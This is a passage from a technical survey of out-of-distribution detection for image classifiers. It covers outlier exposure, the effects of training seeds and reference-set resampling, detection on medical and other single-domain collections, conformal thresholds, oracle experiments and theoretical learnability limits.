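Outlier exposure uses sample outliers to train the classifier itself, so it is not a post-hoc method. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed it in 2018. The classifier learns to label ID images as usual and to give every class the same probability on a large collection of outliers. For an ID image x with label y, an outlier x′ and K classes, the training loss is

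−log p_y(x) − (λ/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

where λ sets the importance of the outliers. With ten classes, the ideal output for an outlier is 10% for each class, so its softmax confidence is as low as possible.

A sufficiently varied collection is meant to teach the classifier to be unsure about other outliers too. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on sources not used in training. However, Lee and Kang cite later work by Hongjun Wang and colleagues in which the advantage of outlier exposure faded as the benchmark grew.

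Lee and Kang's results suggest that fitting a detector to more varied outliers helps, although they did not test outlier exposure. With unsorted class distances and one OOD dataset for fitting, the average hold-out AUROC was 84.8% on ImageNet and 67.0% on CIFAR-100. Fitting on every dataset except the held-out one raised it to 90.1% and 76.1%. The average was still rising at the largest number of datasets the benchmarks allowed, so we can't tell from this experiment how far a much larger collection would raise it.

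Mondal and colleagues use no outliers from other datasets. For a classifier with 100 classes, their method might leave out ten at random, train a new network on the other 90, and treat images of the ten as outliers. It repeats this with other random choices and picks the detector settings that work best on average. The detector then uses those settings on the original network, which was trained on all 100 classes. The artificial outliers come from the same collection as the ID images, so the detector can't rely on a difference in source. The drawback is that the method requires training many additional networks.

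Mondal and colleagues report that, for detectors with many settings, tuning on left-out classes consistently beat tuning on random noise or adversarially altered images. For detectors with few settings, they found no clear advantage. Lee and Kang tried the method on MahaVar's single constant with CIFAR-100. The tuned detector had a lower AUROC than VarRatio, and the chosen value varied by a factor of ten depending on which classes were left out. This result is compatible with Mondal and colleagues' findings, since MahaVar has only one constant to tune.

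### Training runs and a handful of datasets

Differences between detectors can also come from chance in training the classifier. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. The classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, but with SVHN as the OOD dataset, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbours detector had a standard deviation of 14.9 points. Its best and worst runs were 50 points apart, and it could rank first or last of the seven detectors depending on the seed.

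Changing the split between training and test images, or stopping training a few passes earlier, also changed how the detectors ranked. Using a different sample of images from the same OOD dataset made almost no difference. Szyc and colleagues therefore recommend averaging results over several training runs instead of comparing single runs.

Some experiments are more stable than this. The near-OOD results of nearest neighbours, for example, barely varied between OpenOOD's three CIFAR-10 runs. Lee and Kang's main result also seems unaffected by this instability, because both protocols use the same trained network. For the linear detector on CIFAR-100, the inflation averaged 19.8 points and typically varied by about 1.6 points between seeds.

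Lee and Kang found the same pattern on 17 networks, but they tested all the ImageNet classifiers on the same five OOD datasets and all the CIFAR-100 networks on the same six. Repeating the training runs or adding more networks would not show whether the pattern holds for outliers from other datasets.

The hold-out protocol is closer to deployment than the within protocol, but it may still be too easy. The CIFAR-100 benchmark includes both MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers), so a detector tested on MNIST has already been fitted to other images of digits. An operator's outliers may not resemble any dataset in the benchmark.

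Even a detector that requires no fitting can perform very differently across datasets. On the original ResNet-50, VarRatio's AUROC was 70.3% on SSB-hard and 98.9% on Textures. Its average over the five datasets was 88.2%, a poor prediction for either of these two.

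## Skin-lesion images and other specialised collections

Every CIFAR class has the same number of training images, and most ImageNet classes have about 1,300. Specialised collections are usually smaller and less evenly divided among classes. DermaMNIST, a set of small skin-lesion photographs, has 4,693 reference images of its most common class, ordinary moles, and only 80 of its rarest. Its images also look much more alike than ImageNet's, because they all show magnified skin. Small, uneven classes and similar-looking images both cause problems that don't show up on the large benchmarks.

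### Resampling the reference set

A detector computes its class means from a finite reference set, so a different sample of images would have given slightly different scores. Lee and Kang (2026) measured this variation in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*. They kept the network and the test images fixed and built 200 new reference sets by sampling images at random, with replacement, from each class of the original set. An image's instability is the standard deviation of its score across these sets.

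Their detector uses the ordinary distance from an image's feature vector to the nearest class mean, plus a penalty for images unusually close to the overall mean. On DermaMNIST the penalty is zero for 94% of images, and their instability is approximately

T(x) ≈ σ(u) / √n

Here u is the direction from the mean of the assigned class to the image, σ(u) is the standard deviation of that class's reference images along this direction, and n is the number of reference images in the class.

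This is the standard error of the class mean in the direction of the image. If resampling moves the mean towards the image, the distance shrinks by the same amount, but a sideways move hardly changes it. If the cigar-shaped cloud with standard deviations of 3 and 1 contains 100 reference images, an image far out along its length has an instability of 3/√100 = 0.3, and an image off to the side has an instability of 1/√100 = 0.1.

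The formula gives 0.112σ for the rarest DermaMNIST class, which has 80 images, and 0.0146σ for the most common, which has 4,693. If σ is the same in both classes, scores in the rarest are about 7.7 times less stable. Suppose σ is 1 and an image's score is 0.05 above the threshold. If the resampled scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that a new reference set would move the score below the threshold is about 33% in the rarest class and 0.03% in the most common. Halving the instability requires four times as many reference images.

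Lee and Kang compared the full formula, including a term for the penalty, with the measured instability. On DermaMNIST's seven classes, the squared correlation (R²) was 0.923. When they replaced each class's count with the average count and changed nothing else, R² fell to 0.276. The same replacement lowered R² from 0.974 to 0.756 when they used only the three largest classes, where the counts differ by a factor of six.

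Rare lesions may differ from common ones in ways other than their number, so Lee and Kang also assigned reference sets of random sizes to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These sizes still improved the prediction. The formula's main omission is that resampling can change which class is nearest, which happened in 26% of the resampled sets for images in the smallest DermaMNIST class and 7% for those in the largest. Accounting for these changes raised R² from 0.923 to 0.984.

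### Using a score to choose images for review

An operator may treat a high OOD score as a sign of an uncertain verdict and send those images to a person. Lee and Kang compared 11 common scores with the instability of verdicts on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For nine of them, including softmax confidence, energy, ViM, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance, the images that looked most out-of-distribution tended to have the most stable verdicts. The correlations were modest, at −0.36 on CIFAR-100 and −0.19 on ImageNet for Mahalanobis distance, and −0.18 and −0.07 for softmax confidence.

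The shape of the feature clouds causes this. An ordinary image differs from its class mean mostly along directions in which the class varies a lot. A very unfamiliar image differs in many directions at once, and the class varies little in most of them, so the image's distance is large but σ(u) is small. Logits behave similarly because they tend to fall as the distance to the class means grows. The two exceptions, local intrinsic dimension and the variation in an image's distances to its neighbours within the assigned class, estimate local spread instead.

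The table shows the average instability of the images left unreviewed when images are chosen for review by their scores, relative to choosing at random, for review rates from zero to half of all images. Negative figures are better. The DermaMNIST column uses the three largest classes.

| Score used to choose images | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of neighbour distances | −7.0% | −8.8% | −19.7% |
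| Local intrinsic dimension | −5.6% | −6.8% | −19.7% |
| Energy | +2.0% | +3.0% | −14.3% |
| Softmax confidence | +2.3% | +1.9% | −6.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.9% | +3.2% | +13.1% |

Energy and softmax become useful on DermaMNIST because logits there also reflect how common each class is. Images with low logits are more often assigned to a small class, whose mean is uncertain. Mahalanobis distance doesn't use the class counts and does worse than random choice on all three datasets.

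Lee and Kang showed instability only in their simple distance detector, and they did not resample the reference set for each of the 11 scores. A stable verdict can also be wrong. The OOD score is not a reliable way to find verdicts that more reference data might change, but these results are no reason to stop using it for detection.

### Classifiers trained on a single domain

A larger reference set doesn't help if the classifier ignores what makes an image unusual. All the images in a histology collection, for example, show stained tissue under a microscope. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that a classifier trained on such a collection discards the features the images share, because these features don't help to tell the classes apart.

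Suppose an image has just two properties, texture and colour. Tumours have a texture of 1, healthy tissue has −1, and every slide has a colour of 5. Colour doesn't help predict the class, so the usual penalty on large weights pushes the weight on colour towards zero. A satellite photograph with a texture of 1 and a colour of −5 then gets the same feature value as a tumour, and no score computed from that feature can separate them.

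The researchers trained ResNet-50 classifiers on eight collections: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and household waste. They left out about a third of the classes in each collection to use as outliers from the same domain. The outliers from other domains were standard sets such as SVHN and Textures, plus chest X-rays. They also computed the effective rank of each classifier's features

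r = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of the total variance along principal direction i. Like the participation ratio, it estimates how many directions the features really use.

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but the effective rank was 5.2 for the colon classifier, which had six classes, and 65.3 for the food classifier, which had 67. Six of the eight classifiers used about one direction per class. The exceptions were rocks (308 directions for five classes) and waste (79 for six), where images of the same class vary a lot. A fine-tuning experiment supports the claim that training causes the loss. When the researchers fine-tuned DINOv2, which had learned from varied images, on a single domain, its effective rank fell and detection errors generally rose.

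However, a low rank is not enough to predict poor detection. The clothing and food classifiers both used about one direction per class, but when the Mahalanobis distance threshold was set to catch 95% of outliers from other domains, the share of ID images rejected (FPR95) was 6.3% for clothing and 52.2% for food. The lost directions also retained some information. In 38 of 40 tests across the eight collections, outliers had more of their feature vector outside the main directions than ID images did. This may be why Mahalanobis distance, which gives extra weight to low-variance directions, had half the error of softmax confidence.

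The proposed repair changes the training. A frozen DINOv2 network acts as a teacher and computes its own features for every training image. The method removes the directions that separate the class means from the teacher's features, which leaves mostly style and other variation within classes. The classifier then learns two tasks at once, naming the class and predicting this remainder r(x). Its loss is

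cross-entropy + λ (1 − cos(h(z), r(x)))

where z is the classifier's feature vector and h is a small extra network. The teacher and the extra network are not needed after training. The table gives average FPR95 over the eight collections.

| Detector | Other domains, standard | Other domains, with teacher | Held-out classes, standard | Held-out classes, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
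| ViM | 26.4% | 15.7% | 70.1% | 60.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Softmax confidence | 51.3% | 42.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |

The repair roughly halved the error of Mahalanobis distance on other domains, but new classes from the same domain remained very hard to detect. It also lowered accuracy on yoga poses by 4.1 points, but accuracy on the other collections stayed about the same or improved. When the classifier was itself a fine-tuned DINOv2, the error of Mahalanobis distance on other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%.

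Mahalanobis distance on the teacher's own features had an FPR95 of 1.1% on other domains, much better than the repaired classifiers, but 81.2% on held-out classes, worse than the standard classifiers. An operator able to run both networks could therefore use the frozen teacher to detect images from other domains and the classifier's own detector only for new classes.

### Mahalanobis distance in medical scans

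Detector rankings on ImageNet don't carry over to medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on cell images from tumours, video frames from gallbladder operations and brain scans. The near-OOD images came from other cancer types, other operations and stroke patients, among other sources. The table gives near-OOD AUROCs.

| Detector | Tumour cells | Surgery | Brain scans |
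|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% |
| ASH | 56.0% | 40.2% | 76.5% |
| Softmax confidence | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% |

ASH, the best near-OOD detector in the 2023 ImageNet comparison, performs worse than chance on surgical images. Classifier confidence fails there because the network often assigns higher confidence to unfamiliar instruments than to known ones. When it labelled an instrument "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on ID frames and 94% on frames from robotic operations on pigs.

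The first row probably overstates how well the multi-layer version, Lee and colleagues' original detector, would do in a hospital, because the sample outliers used to fit its layer weights came from the same datasets as the test images. The detector also seems to respond largely to the equipment. It separated one set of tumour cells almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory had all changed, but did much worse on another set where only the cancer type was new. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a similar pattern, in which Mahalanobis distance tends to detect changes of context well and new classes poorly.

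The best layer for detection depends on what is unusual about the image. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, computed the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in a ResNet-18 trained on chest X-rays. They pasted grey squares or white rings onto the scans. Larger squares were easier to detect. Early layers detected squares best, while the AUROC for rings peaked at a different depth. Layer weights fitted to one shape worsened detection of the other.

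They then repeated the test with real differences. In one experiment, the classifier's training data included no scans with a pacemaker. In the other, the training scans showed only men, and the OOD scans showed women. The table gives AUROCs, with the number of the best operation in brackets.

| Unfamiliar scans | Last hidden layer | Best single layer | Sum of all layers but the last |
|---|---|---|---|
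| Pacemakers | 57.1% | 75.1% (51) | 71.4% |
| Women | 55.6% | 72.2% (44) | 70.3% |

The last hidden layer, which most studies use, does little better than guessing. In ResNet-18, the best layer for detecting pacemakers was deeper than the best layer for detecting the patient's sex, but in VGG16 it was shallower (operations 40 and 43). An operator can't find the best layer without examples of the outliers, so Anthony and Kamnitsas propose using four detectors at different depths and rejecting an image if any of them flags it. Averaged over ID and OOD scans, this method was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted sum. They chose the four thresholds using the same kinds of outliers as in the test, so the 71.4% is an upper limit.

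Skin lesions are even harder. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) used 1,535 images of lesions that don't arise from pigment cells as ID, and lesions that do, such as moles and melanomas, as OOD. None of the nine detectors did much better than chance, with AUROCs between 49.0% and 59.2%. Mahalanobis++ scored 57.2%, although it had reached 99.99% when separating tumour cells from unrelated cell samples. The paper's own detector did best. It compresses and rebuilds each feature vector, then applies Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction error.

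The small reference set may be part of the reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The outliers are also very similar to the ID images, and the network had not been trained on skin lesions. Variety within each class is another possible cause. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest* (2020) argues that lesions of the same type differ too much for a single normal distribution to describe them.

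### Thresholds from conformal p-values

An operator with a small collection also has few images for setting the threshold. Conformal p-values give a guarantee on false alarms that holds for any number of images and any score. The operator sets aside n ID images that played no part in training the classifier or computing the detector's means, and scores them. The p-value of a new image x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images with scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

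With 999 calibration images, nine of which score at least as extreme as the new one, p is (1 + 9)/1,000 = 0.01.

If the new image comes from the same source, nothing distinguishes it from the calibration images, so it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has a 1% chance of being among the ten most extreme. An operator who rejects every image with p ≤ 0.05 will reject at most 5% of ID images on average. Unlike the factory charts, this method doesn't require the features to follow a normal distribution.

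Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over calibration sets, while an operator usually has only one. With 999 calibration images and continuous scores, the false-alarm rate of a detector set to 5% has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points between calibration sets. With 99 images it is 2.2 points, so some operators would get twice as many false alarms as intended. Bates and colleagues also construct more cautious p-values, which hold the false-alarm rate to the intended level for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but can miss more outliers.

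The size of the calibration set also limits how small a p-value can be. With 80 images, the minimum is 1/81, or about 1.2%, so a detector calibrated only on DermaMNIST's rarest class could never reject an image at the 1% level.

All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so an unlucky set makes them all too low or too high together, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. This matters for an operator who tests many images and wants to limit the share of alarms that are false, which was six in seven in the earlier example of 10,000 images. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for choosing a cutoff from a batch of p-values, can limit this share, and Bates and colleagues prove that it still does so on average with conformal p-values. But it needs very small p-values when outliers are rare. With 10,000 images and a limit of 10% on the share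 of false alarms, it flags the k images with the lowest p-values only if those p-values are all at most k/100,000. With 999 calibration images, no p-value is below 0.001, so the procedure flags either at least 100 images or none.

### When the hospital changes

A 5% false-alarm rate is an average over ID images, and the rates for individual classes can differ widely. Moles make up 67% of DermaMNIST's reference images, so a detector that rejected 2% of moles and 11% of all other known lesions would have an overall rate of 5%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021) found that classes with fewer training images contributed more false alarms. The average also depends on which patients come in. If moles made up half of the known lesions at a clinic, the same detector would reject 6.5% of those lesions overall.

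*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports two problems with conformal prediction, a related method that lists possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the list includes the right one. On skin lesions, the lists included the right diagnosis more often than guaranteed for moles and less often for every other class, including melanoma. On tissue slides, the guarantee failed when the mix of classes changed and when the slides came from other clinics. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee.

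A new scanner or hospital breaks the guarantee because its images aren't interchangeable with the calibration images. Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, measured this with 3,000 calibration X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a false-alarm rate set to 5%. Their score comes from a classifier trained to tell real X-rays from generated ones, not from an ordinary OOD detector, but the threshold works the same way. The detector wrongly flagged 4.8% of new NIH X-rays and 59.4% of genuine X-rays from an Indiana University collection. Using features from a medical image model instead lowered the Indiana rate to 15.9%.

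Even where the guarantee holds, the detector may catch few outliers. A detector that scored images at random would reject 5% of ID images and only 5% of outliers. Shahriyar and colleagues saw a less extreme version of this when they saved the images as compressed JPEG files. With the old threshold, the detector flagged 98.7% of the generated X-rays, but also 82.0% of the genuine ones. Recalibrating on compressed genuine images cut false alarms to 6.5%, but the detector then caught only 48.6% of the generated X-rays.

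## How much error remains when a detector is shown the outliers

A detector can miss an outlier for two reasons. The network's features may not distinguish it from known images, or they may distinguish it but the scoring rule uses them poorly. A better scoring rule can fix only the second problem. To measure the two separately, Li and colleagues gave detectors the outliers themselves, which operators don't have.

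### The oracle experiment

They used two ResNets, with 18 and 50 layers, and two vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and the larger ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet-1k. The three outlier sets were ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. For each network and outlier set, they trained a linear classifier, which they call the oracle, to separate the feature vectors of ID images from those of the outliers. They then tested it on held-out images from the same two sources.

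They also computed the Mahalanobis distance both with all the features and with only the leading principal components of the combined ID and OOD features. They tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 components and kept the number that gave the highest AUROC, so this choice also used the outliers.

We can divide the error of the Mahalanobis distance into three parts by comparing the three AUROCs. Suppose the distance has an AUROC of 70% with all the features and 84% with the selected components, and the oracle has an AUROC of 94%.

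| Part of the error | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable features | 100 − 94 | 6 points |
| Irrelevant directions | 84 − 70 | 14 points |
| Remainder | 94 − 84 | 10 points |

In the real experiment, selecting components raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. With the two transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle, so irrelevant directions caused almost all of the avoidable error. On the harder outlier sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate outliers from in-distribution images.

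The earlier example with 500 uninformative directions shows why dropping directions can help so much. The outlier's squared distance was 30 more than a typical ID image's, which was less than one standard deviation of the ID images' squared distances. If the detector keeps only 32 directions and they still contain the extra 30, the standard deviation falls to 8, and the outlier is almost four standard deviations above a typical ID image.

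The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to have a similar effect using ID data alone. On ImageNet-OOD they helped with the ResNets, but with the transformers they made little difference or did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance. The selected components beat both methods on every network.

But an operator can't obtain the 10-point gain, because which components work best depends on the outliers. For ViT-S/16, the top 32 components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection on ImageNet-OOD but made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Lee and Kang's fitted detectors, which learned to recognize a particular dataset, failed similarly on other datasets.

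Fitting the ID data more closely doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues took the normal distributions behind the Mahalanobis distance for a ResNet-50 and gradually replaced their covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. As they did, the distributions fit ImageNet's features worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step.

### Limits of a linear oracle

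A linear classifier can miss a difference that another rule would detect, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any method based on features. Suppose ID images have a single feature that follows a standard normal distribution, while half the outliers are centred at 4 and the other half at −4, with the same spread. Any linear score has an AUROC of 50%, because it ranks one half of the outliers correctly and the other half backwards. Scoring images by their distance from zero gives an AUROC of 99.5%.

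The oracle also uses only the features just before the final layer. Earlier layers can contain information that those features have lost. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, for example, the best single layer detected far more than the last one.

The oracle's error can also be misleadingly low. It trains on images from the same outlier dataset as the test, so it may separate two collections by their style without detecting any new objects. ImageNet-OOD limits this problem because its images come from ImageNet's parent collection, so the oracle's errors there are the most informative of the three.

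Lee and Kang's within protocol is a very similar test. On ImageNet, their linear detector on whitened features averaged an AUROC of 98.9%, against 89.1% for VarRatio, which needs no outliers. By this measure, about 10 of VarRatio's 11 points of error came from the scoring rule and about one from the features. ImageNet-OOD was not among their outlier sets, so the estimate doesn't contradict the results on it, but it suggests that missing features are a small part of the problem on the standard benchmarks.

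### Feature distance, label uncertainty and novelty

The clearest evidence for missing features comes from Li and colleagues' small experiment with dogs. Their network classified airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance was close to chance at detecting dogs as outliers (an AUROC of 53.7%). When the researchers plotted the features along their two main directions, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats. The plot shows only two of the network's 512 dimensions, though, so the dogs might still differ from the cats in the others. Fitting an oracle to the dogs would show whether they do.

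In a similar test, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks classified many dogs as trucks with almost the same confidence as it had on real trucks, so confidence failed to distinguish these outliers.

Li and colleagues conclude that these methods answer the wrong questions. A feature-based detector measures whether an image's features are far from the training features. A logit-based detector measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign. Neither is the same as whether the image comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it does is

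P(OOD | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x))

where p and q are the densities of the ID and OOD images and π is the share of outliers. To rank images by this probability, a detector needs the ratio q(x)/p(x), but ID data provide information only about p.

Their example of how p alone can mislead is a collection of images with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. Half the images show dogs and half show cats, each spread evenly over the breeds. A model that learns how often each breed appears gives a typical dog a hundredth of the probability it gives a typical cat, but this difference doesn't help detect cars or birds.

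The argument shows that feature distance and label uncertainty are only proxies for novelty and can fail, but not that they fail often. They are still useful if they usually accompany novelty. How often unfamiliar images also have unusual features has to be measured, and benchmark results vary widely with the choice of outliers. Any method that uses only ID data also has to replace q with an assumption, so the right question can't be answered without some knowledge of the outliers.

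Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and added an "anything else" class with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on sample outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, it improved detection on most sets of new classes, though not on MNIST's digits. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that looked different from the training images. A network trained to give low confidence to many kinds of image can also give low confidence to a blurred picture of a known object.

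### Larger networks and broader training

If a network lacks the features that distinguish dogs from cats, training on more kinds of images might supply them. Li and colleagues tested this on 12 networks, from a ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer trained on a huge collection of web images. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error fell slowly as the networks grew and was still more than 5 points for the largest. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle on every network, and choosing the best components again closed much of the gap.

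Scale helped ordinary detectors. With softmax confidence, the FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 77.4% for a ResNet-50 to 56.2% for the large DINOv2 network, which still left more than half of the outliers accepted as known images.

In a wider comparison of 54 networks, softmax detection generally improved with ImageNet accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, detection performance varied more among networks of similar accuracy, and the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. However, ImageNet-OOD takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already seen the outlier classes during pretraining. This is good evidence that broader training can supply missing features, but weaker evidence that it helps with objects the network has never seen.

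Two later results suggest that large pretrained networks often have the features needed to detect outliers but lack a suitable score. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, SigLIP2-g detected most of the outliers once it was given their names. In the work on specialised collections, a frozen DINOv2 network was excellent at detecting images from other domains but worse than the ordinary classifiers at detecting new classes within a domain. Broad features also describe many differences that don't matter for a particular task, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding about irrelevant directions.

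### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

Another proposed remedy is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. Their total uncertainty is the entropy H of their average prediction, which splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + disagreement

Suppose two networks classify an image as a cat or a truck. If both give each class 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and there is no disagreement. If one gives cat 99% and the other gives truck 99%, their average is still 50% for each class, but disagreement accounts for 0.92 of the 1 bit.

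Li and colleagues object that disagreement among plausible models reflects a shortage of training data. As ID data accumulate, the range of plausible models narrows and they disagree less, although outliers remain just as possible. To show this, they trained a final layer on features from an ImageNet ResNet-18 to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used an approximate Bayesian method to estimate a range of plausible weights for that layer. With more training images, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the result for a single set of weights.

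This experiment varied only one linear layer on top of fixed features, and enough data will determine that layer's weights. Separately trained networks can agree on every training image and still disagree elsewhere, because the ID data don't determine their outputs there, so the result is stronger evidence against last-layer approximations than against full ensembles. Full ensembles may also fail to disagree on outliers, because networks trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks don't have to learn the features that would distinguish a dog from those classes.

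### When no rule can succeed

Even an ideal learner with unlimited ID data faces limits. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers a collection of possible pairs, each with an ID distribution and an OOD distribution. The learner knows the collection but sees only samples from the ID distribution in one pair. Detection is learnable if, as the number of samples grows, the learner's expected error approaches the lowest that any allowed rule could reach. This must hold for every pair in the collection and every share of outliers.

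They prove that this is impossible if the collection contains every pair, unless the allowed rules all accept and reject the same inputs. The main obstacle is overlap between the two distributions. For example, suppose ID points are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and outliers evenly between 1 and 3. If the share of outliers is α, the error of a rule is

R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

where R_in is the share of ID points it rejects and R_out is the share of outliers it accepts. Half of each group lies between 1 and 2, where accepting a point risks one kind of error and rejecting it risks the other. R_in and R_out therefore always add up to at least 50%.

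If 10% of the test points are outliers, the best rule accepts everything between 1 and 2, and if 90% are outliers, the best rule rejects everything there. Each rule has an error of 5% in its own case. But the ID samples are the same in both cases, so the learner has no basis for choosing different rules, however many ID samples it has. The errors of any single rule in the two cases add up to R_in + R_out, which is at least 50%, so at least one of them is 25% or more.

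The general proof uses the same idea. The error of a fixed rule changes linearly with α. The lowest possible error is zero at both ends of α's range, where a rule can accept or reject everything, but positive in between, so no fixed rule can achieve the lowest error at every α.

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of outliers, so it avoids this conflict. In the example, ranking the points from 0 to 1 highest, those from 1 to 2 next and the rest lowest gives an AUROC of 87.5%. A detector can therefore do better than guessing even when the problem is "not learnable". AUROC still has a similar limit when the outliers can come from more than one distribution, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

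If the outliers instead lie between −1 and 1, the best ranking puts the points from 1 to 2 above those from 0 to 1, the reverse of the best order for the original outliers. Each ranking reaches 87.5% on the outliers it suits and 62.5% on the others. No ranking can average more than 75% over the two cases, and ID data can't show which case applies.

Photographs of dogs and cats don't overlap as pictures, but their features might, as in the three-class network. Indistinguishable features create the overlap that these proofs require, even when the images are easy to tell apart. Fang and colleagues suggest that overlap may make some near-OOD tasks unlearnable, and say there is still no theory of when near-OOD detection is feasible.

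### Which restrictions make detection learnable

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that even when the inlier and outlier distributions don't overlap and the learner may choose any rule, every learner has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) for some pair of such distributions, where α is the share of test points that are outliers. If α is 10%, this minimum is 9%. Accepting every point gives an error of 10%, so in the worst case a detector can hardly improve on having none.

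The proof relies on gaps between samples. Suppose a learner has seen many ID points between 0 and 1. Any other point in that range lies in a small gap between samples. The ID distribution might cover that gap, or it might exclude it, with all the outliers at that one point. A learner that accepts the point may therefore accept every outlier, but one that rejects all such points rejects nearly all ID data.

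This outcome is extremely pessimistic because it assumes that an adversary chooses the outliers after seeing how the learner behaves. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do better in practice because real data have helpful properties and nobody chooses the benchmarks to defeat a particular method.

They therefore look for assumptions that make detection learnable, in either of two senses. In the weaker sense, the learner eventually succeeds on every pair, but the number of samples it needs depends on the pair. In the stronger sense, the same number of samples is enough for every pair.

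| Assumption | Weaker sense | Stronger sense |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Outliers more than a known distance τ from all ID data | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and either density changes gradually | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | No | No |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex with a density | Yes | No |

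The negative results mean that no learner succeeds on every pair that satisfies the assumption. The negative results for convex regions hold in two or more dimensions.

If a group's density changes gradually and is zero wherever the other group lies, it must also be small nearby, which helps by keeping most of the two groups apart. A convex region has no holes, so everything between ID samples must also be ID. But if the ID data has no density, nearly all of it could lie on the region's curved edge, where new points fall outside the shape formed by earlier ones.

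Fang and colleagues had already found some cases in which detection is learnable. For fully connected networks, when the ID and outlier distributions don't overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR's size, so this result offers little practical reassurance. Detection is also learnable when the number of possible ID distributions is finite, provided that for each one a single rule works almost as well as possible on every outlier distribution that might accompany it.

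The assumption closest to existing detectors is a minimum distance τ between ID points and outliers. The learner accepts a new point if it lies within τ of any training sample, which is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a fixed threshold. It never accepts an outlier, and with more samples it accepts almost all ID points. Garov and Chaudhuri say that many benchmarks have this separation and give ImageNet against ImageNet-O as an example. Yet *In or Out?* found ImageNet objects in a fifth of the ImageNet-O images it checked, so at least part of that set overlaps with ImageNet in content.

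The number of samples that guarantees success also grows extremely fast with the number of features. The proof divides the ID region into small cubes and requires enough samples to reach nearly all of those that matter. With n features and an ID region at most R across, the bound on the number of cubes is

(2√n · R/τ)ⁿ

For 512 features and a region twice as wide as τ, this bound is about 10¹⁰⁰² samples. Real features vary in far fewer directions, so a detector may need far fewer samples. But the learner must know τ in advance, and it can't tell from ID images alone how close the outliers will be.
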